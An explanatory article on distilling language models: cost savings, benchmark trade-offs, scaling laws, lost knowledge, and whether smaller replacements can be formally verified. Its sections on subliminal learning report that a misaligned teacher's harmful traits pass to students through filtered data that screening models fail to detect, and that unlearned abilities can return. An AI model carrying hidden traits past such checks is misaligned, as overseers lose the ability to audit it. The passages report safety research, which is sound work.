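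*On-Policy Transition Distillation* (2026) compares how each model's prediction changes from layer to layer, so it doesn't need to pair heads. Students gave more correct answers when these changes resembled the teacher's, and training on them gave the best overall results when combining specialists. But two models' predictions can change in the same order even if the models use different circuits.

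## How much cheaper does distillation make inference, and what is lost?

Companies distill models mainly because a smaller model costs less to run, whether or not it works like its teacher internally. The saving depends on how many weights the student uses for each token and how many tokens it writes. Distillation can also make a model cheaper to train, but that doesn't make the finished model faster.

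### Six students of DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, generated 800,000 samples with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They then trained six existing open models on this text. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The students use all of theirs:

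| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Billions of weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 37 |
| Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 70 |
| Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 32 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 14 |
| Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 8 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 7 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 1.5 |

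The student with 7 billion parameters does about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token and solves 70% as many contest problems. The 32-billion-parameter student does only 14% less arithmetic than R1, and the 70-billion-parameter student does almost twice as much. The larger students mainly save memory. At 16 bits per weight, R1 would need 17 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to store its weights, while the 32-billion-parameter student's weights would fit on one.

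Smaller students lose more on some tests than on others. On MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems, the smallest student scored 83.9 and R1 scored 97.3. On the science test, the same student scored 33.8, where guessing among the four options would score about 25.

A smaller model does less computation per token, but it can do more per answer if it writes more tokens. On a set of contest problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A student with 7 billion parameters that wrote as much as R1 would perform about 123 trillion operations per problem, while a model with 32 billion parameters that answered in 711 tokens would perform about 46 trillion.

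The measured speedup can also be smaller than the reduction in size. *STAR-OPD* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter student that learned to pick out opinions in reviews from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student was an eighth of the teacher's size but processed reviews only 2.18 times as fast on the same type of chip. One likely reason is that layers run one after another, and a model an eighth the size of its teacher usually has more than an eighth as many layers.

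### Cheaper to train, not to run

Yang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, started with a student of 8 billion parameters that had already trained on a teacher's text. They improved one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
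|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better model in a tenth of the computing time, but both finished models have 8 billion parameters, so they need the same amount of computation per token. The student saves computation at inference only when it replaces a larger model, such as Qwen3-32B, one of the two teachers Alibaba used for its small models. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4 on AIME 2024 and 65.7 on LiveCodeBench. The student came within seven points of those scores with a quarter of the weights.

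The report also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the distilled model solved 93.3% at least once, compared with 90.0% both before training and after reinforcement learning. The contest has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

The 1,800 hours don't include making the teacher, and the same omission matters for other low figures. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 58.3 on AIME 2024 in about 32 GPU-hours. They say the Polaris project needed at least 5,376 GPU-hours to get a comparable result by running reinforcement learning directly on the same model. But the 32 hours don't include the reinforcement learning that their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had already gone through.

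That teacher was weaker than some of the students it improved. When a 7-billion-parameter student imitated it directly, the student's score fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the teacher's 51.3. When Feng and colleagues, like Heo and colleagues, instead compared the teacher with an earlier version of itself, the same student's score rose to 63.1.

Moving the teacher's predictions between chips also adds to the work of training, since each token comes with a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) reports a run that sent the teacher's internal vectors instead, which took up 68 gigabytes rather than the 1.5 terabytes needed for the full predictions. The whole run used 56 GPU-hours.

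### When does distilling beat ordinary training?

The Alibaba and DeepSeek students were already trained before distillation. Developers can also distill a new model from the start of its training, so it learns from a teacher's probabilities instead of only from text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied when this is worthwhile. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

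The answer depends on which costs count. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens:

| Step | Operations (billions of billions) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 600 |
| Having the teacher read the same text | 1,400 |
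| Training the teacher | 5,880 |
| Total | 7,880 |

For the same total, the developers could instead train the student in the ordinary way on 1.3 trillion tokens, 13 times as many. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gives a lower loss than distillation when the teacher is trained just to make one student.

If the teacher already exists, or will be used to train many students, distillation produces a better model than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation or text. That threshold is higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training matches distillation and can surpass it, because a student that learns only from a teacher also learns the teacher's errors, while an ordinary model trained on more text keeps getting closer to the best its size allows.

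These results concern loss on English web text, not scores on reasoning tests. Song and Zheng point out that the results don't carry over directly to on-policy distillation, where the text the student trains on changes as it learns.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

In the formula of Busbridge and colleagues, a student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap for imperfect imitation. The gap shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more text, but it grows as the teacher improves. These invented figures show what can happen to a student of fixed size:

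| Teacher's loss | Imitation gap | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 2.40 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| 2.20 | 0.55 | 2.75 |

The second teacher is better than the first, and so is its student. The third teacher is better still, but the student can't match its predictions closely enough to benefit. The teacher's size has no separate effect in the formula, so a large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot of training are equally useful if their losses are equal, although the large one takes more compute to run.

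A similar problem appears when students learn from written reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Some solutions were long, with second thoughts and corrections, and others were short. In a separate comparison, the solutions came from a teacher with 72 billion parameters or one with 3 billion. Here are the students' average scores on five mathematics tests for the Qwen2.5 family:

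| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning or large teachers. Their evidence on long reasoning is fairly strong, because the Llama students also started to benefit from it at about that size. Their evidence on large teachers is weaker, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student did equally well with either teacher and the Llama student of that size did slightly better with the large one.

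A student's size may also matter less than its earlier training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. Small models can also learn from R1's long reasoning. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9 on MATH-500 after training on it, though with 800,000 samples instead of 7,500.

Li and colleagues address this by mixing different kinds of solutions in the training data. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportions gave 45.8.

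Agents that carry out long tasks may need a different mixture. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) let a student act for several steps, mistakes included, and then had the teacher write the whole next action. This gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the student began that action, the success rate was the lowest in all 12, and the drop was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 14-billion-parameter one. The teacher often could not correct a bad command once the student had written half of it. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra written guidance, so the experiment tested training methods and did not produce a model that was cheaper to run.

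### What students lose

Rare facts are the clearest loss. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, R1 could store 168 gigabytes of knowledge, and its smallest student could store less than 0.4 gigabytes.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used invented arithmetic to measure how little new knowledge on-policy distillation with reverse KL passes on. Each fact was a random table that gave a digit for every pair of digits, so a model could learn it only by memorizing it. The skill was to combine results in a branching calculation, where the model has to set one result aside while it works out another. The students knew most of the tables but had only learned to do calculations that don't branch.

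After learning from teachers that could do branching calculations, four students averaged 79% on calculations whose structure neither they nor the teachers had trained on. After learning from teachers that knew extra tables, they averaged 13% on single lookups in those tables and 0.5% on chains of lookups. On real questions, distillation with reverse KL raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

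Models trained on long written solutions also seem to learn the way of working more than the content. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on incorrect solutions improved from 13.1% to 34.6% accuracy on the same problems. Training on correct solutions raised accuracy to 36.4%. If the model had mainly memorized what it read, it would have repeated the wrong answers.

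Memorizing less of the training text can be an advantage. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students reproduced less of their training text than models with ordinary training, yet predicted new text better. The students also did not pick up most of the passages that only the teacher had memorized. This is useful if the passages contain private information, but less so if they are the only source of an obscure fact.

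Students can also do badly on material unlike their training text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares two distilled models on AIME 2024 and on the same contest in 55 languages:

| Student | In English | Average over 55 languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B | 50.4 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 36.1 |

The two performed about equally well in English, so testing only in English would have missed the difference. Qwen3's original training text covered 119 languages, while DeepSeek optimized R1 for Chinese and English, so the difference probably comes from the models' training data and not from distillation itself.

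Small distilled models can also fall further behind large ones as inputs get longer. When answering without extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 95.1 on a test of finding information in texts of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 98.4 for Qwen3-32B. In texts of about 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 66.0 and Qwen3-32B scored 85.6. A small model trained without a teacher might have the same weakness, but it matters to anyone replacing the large model with the small one, whether or not distillation caused it.

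*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) therefore proposes that developers publish a statement with each student model, listing the abilities they tried to preserve, the conditions they tested and the losses they accepted. A single average score would not show most of the losses above.

### Other ways to make a model cheaper

Distillation is an alternative to several other methods, but it is often combined with them. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which saves arithmetic by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, though it needs enough memory for all of them. Before Alibaba distilled it, the model performed about as well as an ordinary one with 14 billion parameters.

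Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one guess ahead. The small model might propose four tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If it accepts each guess with a probability of 80%, each pass produces 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The checking rule ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. A distilled student works well as the small model because it has learned to predict what its teacher would write. The method saves time by reading the large model's weights less often, but it doesn't reduce the total arithmetic.

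Quantization keeps the network and stores each weight in fewer bits. For example, it might replace weights of 0.89, 0.91 and 0.92 with references to a single value, 0.91. With eight such values to choose from, each reference takes 3 bits, compared with 32 for the original weight.

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Code LLMs into Lightweight Executables*, combined quantization with a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a computer can run. Their tool, DITTO, takes about 17 minutes to turn a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters into an executable for an ordinary laptop. They tested the two parts of the method separately on Code Llama-7B:

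| Version | Memory | Tokens per second | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.8 GB | 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Quantization only | 4.2 GB | 0.42 | 36.7% |
| Faster multiplication only | 26.8 GB | 2.4 | 35.4% |
| Both | 4.2 GB | 3.5 | 36.7% |

Quantization saved memory but made the model slightly slower, because the program had to look up every weight. Most of the speedup came from the compiler, which replaced simple matrix multiplication loops with calls to a fast standard library. The largest speedup, 10.5 times, was for another model whose original version ran at only 0.4 tokens per second and needed more memory than the laptop's 24 gigabytes. DITTO was at most 2.2 times as fast as a common 8-bit method.

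Quality dropped somewhat on harder measures. On a second set of problems, the share that Code Llama solved within five tries fell from 61.2% to 56.8%.

The result is an ordinary executable program, but it still has every layer of the original network and performs the same roughly 13 billion operations per token, with slightly different weights. No one could learn how Code Llama writes a function by reading the C code, because the learned procedure is still in the weights. DITTO therefore shows that a model can be compiled without extracting its algorithms.

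### Falling prices

Models can become cheaper to run at a given level of ability without distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3 base model with 32 billion parameters beat the company's previous 72-billion-parameter base model on 10 of 15 benchmarks, and it hadn't gone through the distillation stage used for the smaller Qwen3 models.

Distillation is only one reason AI prices fall. Developers have also improved their training data and methods, adopted mixture-of-experts designs and quantization, and moved to better chips. Prices also depend on competition and on how much profit a company wants, so a lower price doesn't always mean the model uses less computation.

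### Distilling a model without permission

Customers who buy access to a model can use its answers to train a rival. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, far less than developing a strong reasoning model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that developers routinely train smaller open models on the written reasoning of leading ones. Some copying may be accidental. DeepSeek says that web pages in the training data for R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding text generated by OpenAI's models during the final phase of that training. Companies can withhold token probabilities and the full reasoning, which leaves less for a student model to learn from, but any answer useful to a customer can also serve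 as a training example.

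## Is the smaller replacement easier to check and trust?

People usually replace a language model to cut costs, but some researchers want a replacement they can check. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover how to do a task and ordinary code to carry it out. Other AI systems would turn the network's method into code and prove that the code meets a specification, an exact statement of what the code must and must not do. Computers that control anything dangerous would run only code that has such a proof.

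Neural networks learn well because training can improve their weights in small steps, while a search through possible Python programs can't proceed as gradually. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this advantage matters only during training, so verified code could then replace the network without running more slowly. A model could write the code directly, as in program distillation, or another AI could extract it from the network's weights.

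Extracting the program from the network is the weakest step. MIPS and the RASP decompiler extracted programs only from small networks that had each learned one task. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export as code a larger share of what they have learned, but he gives no measurements. The claim about speed is also untested for anything as broad as a language model.

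### Proofs that nobody reads

The proving step has advanced much faster. In 2025, Tegmark reported that AI systems could write both a program and its proof for 82% of specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the program already existed and only the proof was missing, the success rate was 96%, up from 68% a year earlier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that at least one of several models solved 96.8% of such tasks, and that the best single model solved 89.2%.

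By October 2026, AI-written proofs covered widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This guarantee assumes that the real processor and operating system behave like their mathematical model in the proofs.

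OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs are about 180 million lines long. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. An extracted program could also be far too long to read, which seems to defeat the purpose of extracting it.

Tegmark replies that people only need to read the specification and run a proof checker, not read the code or the proof. The checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

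A checker can verify the properties that someone has specified, but not the rest of a program's behavior. For example, researchers could not fully explain the long Transformer Programs that rank numbers by frequency. A checker could still confirm that such a program ranks every list correctly, if it does. But if the proof failed, someone would have to find the fault in code that nobody fully understands.

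### What would the proof say?

A specification for sorting only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. File compression has a written standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows that standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the main difficulty. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point applies even more strongly to language.

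The programs that graded search results on "cold bridging" missed a passage because it used unexpected words. A proof could show that such a program always finishes and returns a grade on the scale, but not that the grade is right, because nobody has a formal definition of a relevant passage.

The specification could instead require the program to give the same answers as the original model. But this would preserve the model's mistakes, and the proof would have to cover the model as well as the program. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, for example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

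### Shorter proofs through understanding

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a network without first extracting code from it. Tegmark and Omohundro use a theorem of Gödel's to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But a proof may be at least as long as a list of the network's answers to every possible input, and for a language model, no computer could work through that list.

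In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a network works allows a shorter proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can run a network on all of them and count the right answers. This proves the network's exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion operations.

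The networks use a simple method. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller, and copies what it attends to. In the list 9, 4, 7, 2, the 9 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 7 because it is 2 larger.

A proof can use this structure to skip most lists. The head's output is a weighted mixture, so Gross and colleagues could prove that some lists are never harder than simpler ones. To cover 9, 4, 7, 2, it is enough to check lists that keep the 9 and the final 2 and use at most one of the other numbers, such as 9, 4, 4, 2 and 9, 7, 7, 2. Even shorter proofs consider many of the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each group:

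| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10 in either direction. But unless the proof rules out the possibility that all the errors have the same sign, it must allow for a total error of 100.

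When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's matrices separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They expect this to be a problem in networks with more layers, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded the project, takes this approach with its mechanistic estimates.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the proofs to networks with MLP neurons in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The networks combined two rearrangements of five objects into one. The proof ran three times as fast as testing a network on every pair of rearrangements, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier research groups had given conflicting explanations of such networks. Neither was enough to prove a useful guarantee, which shows that attempting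 a proof can expose gaps in an explanation that sounds convincing.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the Pizza method of modular addition. They found that the MLP layer in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. This let them put an upper bound on the layer's error without running the network on every input. They also found extra waves, at twice the main frequencies, that compensate for the method's weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. These waves help explain why some supposed Pizza networks score more like Clock networks.

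People wrote all these proof strategies by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how software could instead build a proof from features learned from all of a model's layers. In tests on a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful limits for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

### Checking a partly replaced network

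Researchers often interpret a language model using replacement layers whose features are easier to understand. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these interpretations are. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence concerned growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. A safety inspector who relied on these features would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the reworded version.

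Changing one word to a synonym changed many of the 20 strongest features in one set of GPT-2 replacements. The overlap between the features before and after averaged 0.37, about the same as for two sets of 20 that share 11 features. The overlap was much higher, at 0.79, for a set of GPT-2 transcoders. The replacements don't account for all of the change, because the model's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of these rewordings.

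Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a replacement can differ from the original for all inputs close to a given sentence. The gap was larger in later layers. Special training reduced the limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, but they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay the same. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar guarantees about attention, again only for inputs close to a chosen one. Neither method yet gives a guarantee for everything a user might type.

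### What a student picks up unnoticed

A distilled student has no readable parts, so people deciding whether to trust it often check its training data instead. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this check can fail. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, and it came to prefer owls too.

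The student developed a preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them. In experiments with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Harmful behavior also spread to a student from a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers with harmless-looking reasoning. Language models that searched the data for hidden traits could not reliably find them.

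The effect depends on the student's starting weights. Training on number lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output is 2a + b when it continues a list of numbers, and b when someone asks about owls. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The instruction to love owls has the same effect as raising the teacher's b to 1, so the teacher's output on number lists rises to 1. The student trains only on number lists. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so a rises to 0.4 and b to 0.2. The student now matches the teacher on numbers, since 2 × 0.4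 + 0.2 = 1, but its output on owls has also risen to 0.2. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect number lists might not affect answers about owls.

DeepSeek built R1's six students from Qwen and Llama models, so the students probably avoided this problem. The risk is greater when a developer cuts down a copy of the teacher or merges specialists that share a starting model. The later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, slightly widens the condition from a shared starting model to include "behaviourally matched" base models.

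Follow-up work found that the effect also occurs in other models but is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. They used LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

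It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favorite animal with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model did so in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could not run the same checks on GPT-4.1, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The original finding is sound, but it's unclear how often ordinary distillation meets the necessary conditions.

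### Removing an ability for longer

The importance of starting weights can also help developers. They sometimes try to make a model unlearn a dangerous ability, but a little further training often brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models that knew both English and Korean. They trained one to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. They then trained both models on Korean text. The imitator relearned Korean much faster, so its weights must have kept something that its outputs no longer showed.

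A student that started from random weights and imitated the same model relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The result was similar when the teacher had unlearned Korean by ordinary methods. The student copied the teacher's behavior but not the ability hidden in the teacher's weights. Experiments with multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried starting from the unlearned model instead. They damaged it by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repaired it through distillation. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computation. At its strongest, this method matched a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, using 60–80% as much computation.

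The results were weaker for removing weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a working language model. Relearning became slower, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text for the repair. Using an existing small model as the student would be risky, because it may have learned the dangerous ability in its earlier training.

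### A guarantee for one property

Suppose a bank wants to be sure that its assistant never shows one customer another customer's account number. If the assistant is an ordinary program, a checker can follow the number through the code and prove that it never reaches the wrong person, whatever anyone types. If the assistant is a neural network with one layer replaced by code, a proof about that layer isn't enough, because the number can still pass through the others. If the assistant is a distilled student, the bank can only test it. Each test runs faster because the student is smaller, but the bank may still miss the question that makes it reveal an account number.

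The bank may not need to replace the model. Tegmark and Omohundro would let even an unreadable AI system recommend actions, as long as it supplied a proof that each action was safe. Similarly, the bank could put a short, verified program between the model and the customer to block any reply containing someone else's account number. That guarantee would be equally strong for the original model and the student. But if the specification covered only digits, the program would let through a reply that wrote the number in words.
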